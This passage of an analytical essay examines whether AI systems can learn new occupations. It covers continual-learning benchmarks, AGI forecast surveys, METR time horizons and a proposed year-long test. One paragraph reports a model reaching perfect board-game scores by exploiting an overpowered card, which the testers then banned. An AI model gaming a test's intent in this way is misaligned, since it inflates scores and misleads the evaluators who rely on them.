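With a maximum of 100, A achieved 2/30 of its possible gain, or about 7%, and B achieved 20/70, or about 29%.

### Learning unfamiliar games

The quickest learning that researchers have tested is in ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do and what the goal is. About 500 members of the public played in 90-minute sessions of about nine games each, which gave them around ten minutes per game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

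ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two main scores for Astra. It scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. Its best score was 99.9% in a harness that used OpenAI's own features, where it also kept its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. With this harness and the highest reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

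In its launch announcement, OpenAI put the 99.9% next to 7.8% for its older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is therefore the newer model's 62.7% on that harness against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

The difference between Astra's own two scores is just as relevant to learning, because both came from the same model. With low reasoning effort, it scored 17.5% in the standard harness and 98.0% in the other, which let it keep its train of thought between moves. How well a system learns may therefore depend heavily on what it can carry from one step to the next. People also keep their train of thought between moves, so the second harness is arguably the fairer comparison with them.

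A player that learned nothing during an ARC-AGI-3 game would have little chance of winning it. Astra's scores are therefore strong evidence that a machine can learn something small and unfamiliar at least as efficiently as people do, although the benchmark does not measure learning gain directly. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not claim that Astra meets this definition. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

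Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests learning over a longer period, using the obscure board game *Earthborne Rangers*. The player builds a deck of cards and explores a wilderness, completing missions and dealing with dangers. The test covers only the game's introductory part, which takes an experienced person two to four hours. Epoch AI chose the game partly because models were unlikely to have memorised it in training and it needs very little spatial reasoning, which many models are bad at.

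Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a benchmark in which a model plays a game ten times and can achieve up to 21 objectives each time. The model gets the rulebook but has to discover the objectives itself. The first eight playthroughs are for learning, and the model's score is the better of the last two. The model can write notes, which it needs because the harness replaces its context with a summary whenever the context gets too long.

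The first results came in July 2026, when Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported that the scores of three leading models stayed roughly flat even over 30 playthroughs. They remained far below the 20 objectives that one expert had achieved. Models had improved over the previous year, but only because the newer ones began with higher scores.

Much of the problem was fatigue, a game mechanic in which threats remove cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck runs out. The expert lost about 0.6 cards a round and could play about 15 rounds a day. Random play lost 3.5 cards a round, which left about 5 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than 8 rounds, and they did not learn to do better.

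They also explored too little. The choice of deck can double a player's maximum score, so it made sense to try many decks in the unscored playthroughs. Opus 4.8 tried only about a quarter as many as some older models. When Epoch AI gave the models an experienced player's advice, they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so bad notes were not their only weakness. A more detailed guide later helped them more.

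Epoch AI then hired Generality Labs, a company that audits benchmarks, to review the test. The auditors praised it as a game benchmark but thought that, as a test of continual learning, it "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting", meaning that the set-up did not bring out all the models could do. They found that agents filled their notes with anecdotes instead of strategy and left contradictions in them. They suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure, but accepted that the test probably understates how much models could learn.

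The auditors also wanted a way to isolate the effect of notes and summaries. In response, Epoch AI ran a comparison that comes close to measuring learning gain. It gave the same models only two playthroughs, told them to score as highly as possible straight away, and subtracted that score from their score with ten playthroughs. At the time of the audit, the difference was about zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives, nearly a quarter of the total, with ten playthroughs than with two in one version of the experiment. Other leading models achieved two to three more. So some models now get better at this game with practice.

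Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen reported in October that GPT-6 Astra had reached a perfect score in over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Epoch AI banned the card because it let the model avoid much of the planning about fatigue and travel that they wanted to test. Earlier models had used the card without exploiting its full power, and several of them scored about the same after the ban.

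The ban makes the test a better measure of all-round learning, but finding the card was an achievement, and the best human player had used it too. An employer would probably be delighted if a new employee found a shortcut that made half the job unnecessary, though this would be little evidence of how well that person would learn the rest.

Epoch AI also recruited 15 people from its researchers' personal and professional networks, and two dropped out. It paid participants $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus bonuses for high scores. They played through a text interface like the models'. The best of them achieved all 21 objectives. Since the release of Astra, leading models have on average scored above the median person and have occasionally matched the best.

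These comparisons use final scores, though, and the people may have learned more than the models. Before the study, Epoch AI guessed that new players would achieve between 0 and 8 objectives the first time, mostly towards the lower end, and that the models were starting out better than many of them. Learning gains are harder to compare because a person cannot start again without their experience. Epoch AI instead subtracted each person's best score in the first two playthroughs from their best in the final two. People knew that the early games did not count and might have tried less hard in them, which would exaggerate their gain, but Epoch AI checked the records of play and found nobody treating the early games as unimportant.

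### Learning the ways of a workplace

A new employee has to learn how a particular workplace does things, much of which would be wrong anywhere else. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on this kind of knowledge. In one test, an agent answers 40 questions about a product-review database with obscure labels. Prices, for example, are in cents for electronics and in dollars for other products. The agent can run up to 15 trial queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

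The other five tests involve working on a codebase, monitoring radio signals, forecasting disease outbreaks, forecasting sales and playing poker. Each contains a pattern that an agent can discover only through experience. Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that experience should help. To calculate learning gain, Asawa and colleagues also ran each system on every problem with no memory of the others. They divided the gain by the largest possible gain. The table shows some of their results.

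| Way of retaining experience | Model | Share of possible gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Code, a coding harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
| Mem0, which stores and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Whole history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
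| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |

With experience, the best system closed about a quarter of the gap between its initial score and a perfect one. No dedicated memory system clearly beat keeping the whole history in the model's context. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained as much as plain context, but the margins of error for both were at least 6 points. According to Asawa and colleagues, memory systems often preserved false generalisations and outdated beliefs. Plain context keeps the original evidence available when a conclusion turns out to be wrong, but only until the context is full.

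The gains were also very uneven. The top system, Sonnet 4.6 with plain context, improved most at sales forecasting and radio monitoring, and hardly at all at poker, the codebase or disease forecasting. In the radio test, transmitters can fall silent for long periods, and the agent has to keep listing those it detected earlier. A good memory is enough for much of this. In the disease test, the agent has to work out which relationships hold across several studies, despite misleading correlations within each one. Experts thought this was learnable, but no system learned it.

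Some of what the agents learned also stopped helping when conditions changed. GPT-5.4 with plain context improved with practice on problems of the same kind, but showed almost no gain on the first problem after a change. People also struggle with such changes, and the published ranking includes only AI systems, so it does not show whether a human analyst would have done better. The models date from early 2026, and none of the systems changed its weights.

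*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, tests agents on much more varied work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 roles and have five levels each. In one task, the agent works for a team that makes computer chips from an old processor design. It must first list the recent bug fixes that affect the team's chips. Later it uses that list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks the chip's security and writes a notice for customers. An agent that fails a level cannot go on to the next, and the levels it never reaches count as failures.

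The CLE Team tested 17 combinations of model and harness. The models' weights stayed fixed, but the harness could keep notes and skills from one task to the next. The best combination, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed 23.3% of the tasks with two chances to submit its work.

These figures measure how well the agents did the work, which is not the same as how much they learned. The marking is also very strict. Each level has an average of 27 requirements, and the agent fails if it misses one. If it met each requirement independently with a probability of 97%, it would pass such a level only

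0.97²⁷ ≈ 0.44

or 44% of the time. A human professional might fail many of the levels too, but the results include no human baseline to show how many.

The reported median gain of 5.3 percentage points across the 17 combinations comes from comparing runs in which the agent could submit its work once per level with runs in which it could try again after a failure, with feedback on the kind of mistake it had made. This is not a learning gain in the sense used here, because an agent that forgot everything between levels could still benefit from a second attempt. If it had a 50% chance of passing each time and learned nothing from the feedback, two attempts would raise its pass rate to 75%. The CLE Team acknowledges that isolating learning would require a comparison with agents that lose their notes before each new task, but does not report one.

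With two attempts, the typical system passed the second level in 55% of the tasks where it had passed the first, and the fifth level in 80% of those where it had passed the fourth. Agents may have improved with practice, but the rate could also have risen without any learning. The only tasks left by the fifth level were those in which the agent had already passed four levels, and it was probably better suited to those tasks from the start.

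The harness made a large difference to performance. With the same six models, the Hermes-Agent harness passed an average of 28.2% of levels with two attempts, while OpenClaw passed 16.8%. Without the missing comparison, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from keeping better notes and how much from being better at the work in general.

### Starting sooner or finishing better

Experience can help people finish work sooner without improving the result. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether experience improved the speed and the results of AI agents that do machine-learning research. The agents worked through series of three to five related tasks, such as building models to forecast traffic or electricity use, with 30 minutes for each task. One copy of each agent kept its conversation, files and code from earlier tasks, while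 another started every task from scratch.

The researchers measured speed by averaging an agent's best score so far over the whole half hour, counting it as zero until the agent had a working solution. If two agents both finish with a score of 80, but one gets there after 5 minutes and the other after 15, and neither has a working solution before then, the first averages 67 and the second 40.

| Agent's model | Gain in speed measure | Gain in final result |
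|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

All five agents found good solutions sooner with experience, but only Sonnet 4.6 finished with clearly better ones. On average, the experienced copies led by 24 points after a quarter of the allotted time and by 1.2 points at the deadline. Most of the benefit came from reaching a first working solution earlier, which Kimi K3 did about nine minutes sooner with experience. Once the researchers controlled for the timing and quality of the first solution, experience no longer helped any of the agents.

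An employer would value saving nine minutes out of thirty, but a worker could save that time by learning where the files are and which code to reuse, without understanding forecasting any better. There may also have been little left to learn. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol already scored about 80 out of 100 without experience, and the tasks may not have allowed much higher scores.

Qin and colleagues also gave fresh agents written lessons from earlier tasks. In one series, they compared relevant lessons with lessons from an unrelated series and with no lessons. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the unrelated lessons improved the final result about as much as the relevant ones, so the benefit cannot have come mainly from knowledge of that kind of task. Some very specific lessons did harm by leading Sonnet to stick with a weaker type of forecasting model. Most of the comparisons rest on a single pair of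 runs, so the small differences between agents may be due to chance.

In physical work, even a little practice seems to help a great deal at first. *EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen et al., 2026) tested agents in a simulated home, where they chose each action from a list. Without practice, the eight combinations of model and harness completed an average of 8% of the advanced tasks, such as tidying a room. After practicing on two related basic tasks, such as putting a cup on a table, they completed 35% if they could still see the full record of their practice, and 30% if they had only their own summary of it.

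However, most of the benefit came from one basic task, and further practice brought no consistent improvement. Perhaps the agents had mainly learned how the simulator worked, such as having to walk to an object and look at it before picking it up, and one example was enough for that. They still failed about two thirds of the advanced tasks, so they had room to improve.

Epoch AI saw something similar in its board game. It ran some models for 18 playthroughs instead of 10, but stopped doing so in September because the extra practice made little difference. This is what one would expect if Ryan Greenblatt is right that AI systems are better at adapting quickly than at learning over long periods.

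The newest models may keep improving for longer, because a model that takes better notes should get more out of extra practice. Epoch AI stopped doing the 18-playthrough runs before it reported Opus 5.5's gain of five objectives.

### What the tests leave out

None of these tests follows a learner for months. The table shows how much practice each allows and what it compares the results with.

| Test | Practice | Compares with a fresh copy? | Includes people in its results? |
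|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | About ten minutes per game, for a person | No | Yes, about 500 |
| EBR-bench | Ten playthroughs, or 20 to 40 hours for a person | Nearly: the comparison run has two playthroughs | Yes, 13 |
| *Continual Learning Bench* | Tens of problems in each field | Yes | No |
| *Continual Learning Exam* | Up to five levels in each role | No | No |
| Continual AutoResearch | Up to five half-hour tasks | Yes | No |
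| *EmbodiedCLBench* | A few short household tasks | Yes | No |

In these tests, people practice for at most about one working week. Learning over a year may involve difficulties that never come up in a week, such as results that arrive months after the decisions that led to them. Longer tests would also cost more, and cost is already one reason these tests are short.

The work in the tests is also much better documented than a new occupation would be. The board game has a rulebook. The roles in *Continual Learning Exam* already exist, and professionals knew them well enough to write over 16,000 marking criteria. ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to undocumented work, since its players get no instructions, but each game was designed to have a solution, and the score shows when a player has found it.

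None of these studies trained people and machines side by side for a job. EBR-bench comes closest, but it had only 13 human players, some of whom had played the game before, and it measured their gain differently from the models'. Claude Opus 5.5's learning gain of five objectives shows that it benefits from practice, but whether a new occupation would still need people depends on how that gain compares with a human trainee's, after the first week and for as long as the trainee keeps improving.

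## How does the requirement change AGI forecasts, and how could it be tested?

Forecasts of AGI rarely specify whether the system must be able to learn occupations that do not exist yet. Adding that requirement to a definition can only make the date of AGI later or leave it unchanged, because any system that meets the longer definition also meets the shorter one. But forecasters' answers depend so much on wording that comparing two published dates shows very little about the requirement's effect.

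### Every task or every occupation

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Sarma and colleagues report a median of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. A year earlier, the medians had been 2060 and 2164.

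The order is odd, because machines that beat people at every task should also be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But Katja Grace and her colleagues, who organised the survey, told respondents to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether employers would adopt it.

Grace and her colleagues say in their paper on the results, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, that they do not know what caused the gap. Respondents may not have seen an occupation as a bundle of tasks. Before giving a date for all occupations, they also considered particular ones, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded them of the difficulties. Only the version about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

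Framing the question differently moved the estimates by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stayed the same. For example, some respondents gave a probability for a fixed year, while others gave a year for a fixed probability.

Neither version mentions occupations that do not exist yet. Some respondents might have given a later date because they expected new occupations to keep appearing, but the results do not show how many did. The answers are now three years old, though in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still described this as the most recent large survey of experts.

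### The 2026 panel's definition

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives newer forecasts, made in April and May 2026 by a panel that includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. For this panel, an AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median forecast for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

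Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. For the experts, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

and it does not reach 50% until the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because it combines medians from separate questions.)

The comparison in the definition is also "based on 2025 performance". An occupation that begins in 2035 has no 2025 performance, so the question seems to cover only occupations that existed in 2025. A frozen model that could do all of those but learn no new ones would count as an AGI. It would still count if it failed a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, even if those were the tasks that depend most on experience.

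| Forecast | What machines must do | Median date | Includes later occupations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey, tasks | Beat people at every task | 2047 | Not stated |
| 2023 survey, occupations | Beat people at every occupation | 2116 | Not stated |
| 2026 panel, experts | Beat strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | Apparently not |
| 2026 panel, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 | Apparently not |

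Under the panel's rules, AGI has arrived once more than half of the members agree that it has. Someone who expects the other members to be slow to agree should therefore give a later date than the date they expect AGI itself. titotal argued in *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey* that respondents had probably misread an earlier question about what the panel would say. The Institute corrected the wording in its document but maintained that its main findings were unaffected. titotal recommended asking people directly how likely they think AI progress is, and using separate questions to score their accuracy.

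Forecasters could first estimate when a system will be able to do present work, and then how likely that system is to be able to learn new occupations too. If they gave a 40% chance of the first by 2050 and a 70% chance that such a system could also learn new occupations, the chance of a system with both abilities by 2050 would be 28%. Someone who expected learning to come with general ability might put the second estimate at 95%, which would raise the combined chance to 38%. Steven Byrnes would presumably make the second estimate much lower for any system built like today's language models.

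### The 2023 guesses about *t*

In the thread under *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo guessed that *t*, the length of task at which AI beats most experts, would grow tenfold every year and a half, starting from one second in 2023. He called the estimate "very haphazard" and said more careful study might persuade him to double or halve that interval.

Kokotajlo expected growth to speed up as AI took over part of AI research. His table of both forecasts listed 100 seconds for Ngo and 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes) for himself in 2026, and 500 seconds for Ngo and infinity for himself in 2027.

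Ngo's rate gives a rough idea of how much the learning requirement could matter. A working year of 2,000 hours is 7.2 million seconds, so *t* would reach one year in about

2023 + 1.5 × log₁₀(7,200,000) ≈ 2033

If learning a profession is just a longer task, one that takes a person ten years, the requirement would hardly change the forecast. The task is ten times as long as the one-year step, so at Ngo's rate AI would manage it a year and a half later, in about 2035. The requirement could delay AGI by much more if long learning is a different kind of problem, as Byrnes thinks, because progress on other long tasks might not bring AI any closer to solving it.

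### METR's time horizons

METR calls the length of task that an AI agent can complete its *time horizon*. The human time for a task is usually the geometric mean of people's successful attempts. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as a two-hour task. METR runs the agent six times on each task, and the curve it fits to the results is, in simplified form,

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

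*P* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is its 50% time horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of three-hour tasks.

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. The margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours because METR had too few tasks that were hard enough for the model (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May, METR gave Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The panel's median forecasts for the end of the year were between 3 and 4 hours.

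Companies' records of their own work suggest much shorter horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such records to estimate that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam's figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own because it allows for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools.

| Figure for 2026 | Length in seconds | Kind of work |
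|---|---|---|
| Ngo's guess | 100 | Most cognitive tasks |
| Kokotajlo's guess | 2,000 | Nearly all relevant intellectual tasks |
| METR, Claude Opus 4.6, 50% success | About 43,000 | Mainly software tasks |
| METR, Claude Mythos Preview, 80% success | About 11,000 | Mainly software tasks |
| Naam's estimate for OpenAI, 80% success | 960 | Research tasks at the company |
| Naam's estimate for Google, 80% success | 540 | Tasks at the company |

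AI has far exceeded both guesses on METR's tasks, but it falls between them on Naam's figures for real work. Neither comparison shows who was right, because both men were guessing about a much wider range of work. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

Even within one company, AI agents' success varies greatly with the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for running models.

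METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, tried to cover more of this variety. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that models were still weaker at judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of these tests useful, but the best models had improved over the year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

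Two other analyses suggest that METR's overall trend is more reliable than its individual figures, but that extending it is risky. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take people changed the growth rate by less than 10%. However, a systematic error as large as the differences between people would multiply or divide each horizon by 2.3.

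Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are only slightly harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, but that difficulty increases with length beyond 30 minutes. Extending AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The calculation from Ngo's rate treats all tenfold increases as equal, so its estimate of an extra year and a half could be badly wrong.

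These horizons do not measure learning time, because METR times people who are already trained. A model that completes a task requiring years of human training may have acquired the necessary knowledge before the test, so its success does not show that it could learn this knowledge on the job. METR also gives the model no chance to benefit from practice, because the six runs are independent.

### Ng's test

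In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Andrew Ng (2026), a computer scientist known for his online machine learning courses, proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" that includes some learning. A judge designs several days of work for a person or an AI system. Whoever takes the test has a computer with internet access and software such as a web browser and Zoom. The work might be to train as a call centre operator, then take calls and get feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

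Ng wants the judge to keep the work secret until the test begins, because developers tend to adjust their models to any published set of questions. But call centre operator is an existing occupation, so a model might pass by using what it already knew, as with Goertzel's university test. A test lasting a few days also wouldn't show how well the model could learn over a year.

In 2023, a reader of Ngo's post suggested the stricter rule of training the system only on data collected before the test existed. For a whole occupation, this would mean testing the system on work that did not exist when its training data ended.

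### A year in a new occupation

A forecaster could turn the requirement into a question with a definite answer:

*By the end of 2030, will an AI system match the median of twenty novices after twelve months of learning, in at least four out of five occupations that arose after its training data ended?*

One possible occupation is explaining machine-made proofs to mathematicians, if enough employers begin to pay for it. The novices would be mathematics graduates who had never done this work. They and the AI system could search the internet, and would get the same documents and the same number of hours with mentors who had started the work a few months earlier.

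Every month, each participant would explain ten new passages from machine-made proofs. A fresh copy of the AI system, with the original documents but none of the year's experience, would explain the same passages. Judges would see the explanations in a standard format, without knowing who wrote them. They could test each explanation by having mathematicians read it and answer questions about the proof, which would be better than asking the mathematicians whether they liked it.

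Over a year, that comes to

22 participants × 10 passages × 12 months = 2,640 explanations

If three judges spent half an hour on each, they would need 3,960 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. At $100 an hour, the judging would cost about $400,000. Paying each novice $60,000 would add $1.2 million, for a total of $1.6 million before the cost of the mentors and the AI system.

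A simpler option is to use an employer's standard, as in the Epoch AI test that Hong describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). This is useful in a new occupation, where there may be no experts to judge the work, but it does not show how quickly a person would reach the standard.

The table shows an invented result for the year-long test. The fresh copy scored 55 in the first month and 57 in the last, so the work had become about 2 points easier. The gains in the table are adjusted for this.

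| Measure | AI system | Median novice |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level, out of 100 | 55 | 25 |
| Final level | 68 | 74 |
| Gain from experience | 11 | 47 |
| Practice examples used | 4,000 | 300 |
| Cost for the year | $90,000 | $75,000 |

The system fails in this occupation. But if both improved at a steady rate, the system would be ahead for the first ten months, so it would have passed a six-month test. The number of examples also matters, because if the occupation produced only 500 a year, the system could not have had the 4,000 it used.

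A system that started at 80 could also pass with no gain. The forecast question allows this because people would not be needed for work the machine could already do. Someone who thinks an AGI has to learn would also require a minimum gain.

### Choices that change the result

The test rules must specify who may change the system during the year. The strictest rule would freeze the weights and let the system only keep notes. Another would let the system update its own weights without human help. The loosest would let the developer train a new version of the system on the year's records, and the cost should then include the engineers' time. A system might fail under the first rule and pass under the third, so it would be best to run the test under all three and report the results separately.

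The choice of novices matters just as much. If the AI system were exactly as able as they were, it would have about an even chance of beating their median, but only one chance in 21 of beating all twenty. Even the best of twenty may fall short of the 2023 commenter's whole-species standard. If only one adult in a thousand could learn the occupation, the chance that twenty randomly chosen adults included such a person would be

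1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%

The organisers would therefore have to select novices for their aptitude, as an employer would.

Testing a system in more occupations reduces the effect of luck on the result. Suppose a good system has a 90% chance of passing in each occupation, and a mediocre one has a 50% chance. If they have to pass in four out of five, the good system succeeds 92% of the time and the mediocre one 19%. Requiring eight out of ten reduces the mediocre system's chance to about 5% and leaves the good system's almost unchanged, but it doubles the cost of the test.

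The commenter's standard is harder to test, because a system that fails to learn one in ten new occupations would still leave people with work, yet could easily pass a test of five occupations by luck. To be 95% confident that a system fails in fewer than one in ten, the organisers would need 29 passes in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. At $1.6 million per occupation, that would cost about $46 million. The 29 occupations would also have to be typical of new work in general.

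### Leaks, scarcity and delay

Occupations seldom begin on a definite date. People may discuss the work online for years before anyone has it as a job, and some of those discussions may be in the training data. Developers also train models further after the main run, and outsiders may not be able to check what data they used. A high starting score could mean that the system had seen such material or that it generalises well, and testers could not tell which from the score alone.

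Suitable occupations would also be hard to find. Each would have to be new enough to be absent from the training data but established enough to have mentors and a steady supply of work. The census may add a job title decades after the work begins, so the organisers would have to search job advertisements and ask employers. They might find that most of the new titles described old work.

Alternatively, the organisers could invent an occupation by building a simulated company with unfamiliar machines, rules and customers, and keeping it secret until the test began. They could make as many of these as they could afford. But they would have to decide in advance what counts as good work, which the first people in a real occupation often have to work out for themselves.

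The delay may be the most awkward problem with a year-long test. The developer would probably replace the model several times before the test ended. From March to October 2026, OpenAI's estimate of its agents' success on two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled from 23% to 46%. A question that closes at the end of 2030 would also miss any system released in 2030, because the last test would have to begin by the end of 2029.

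The organisers could publish results every month and start a new group of novices and a new model every three months. They could also give the old model's notes to its successor and let it continue the work, as an employer would. This would keep the test up to date, but the successor would have different weights, so these runs would belong in the version of the test that allows retraining.
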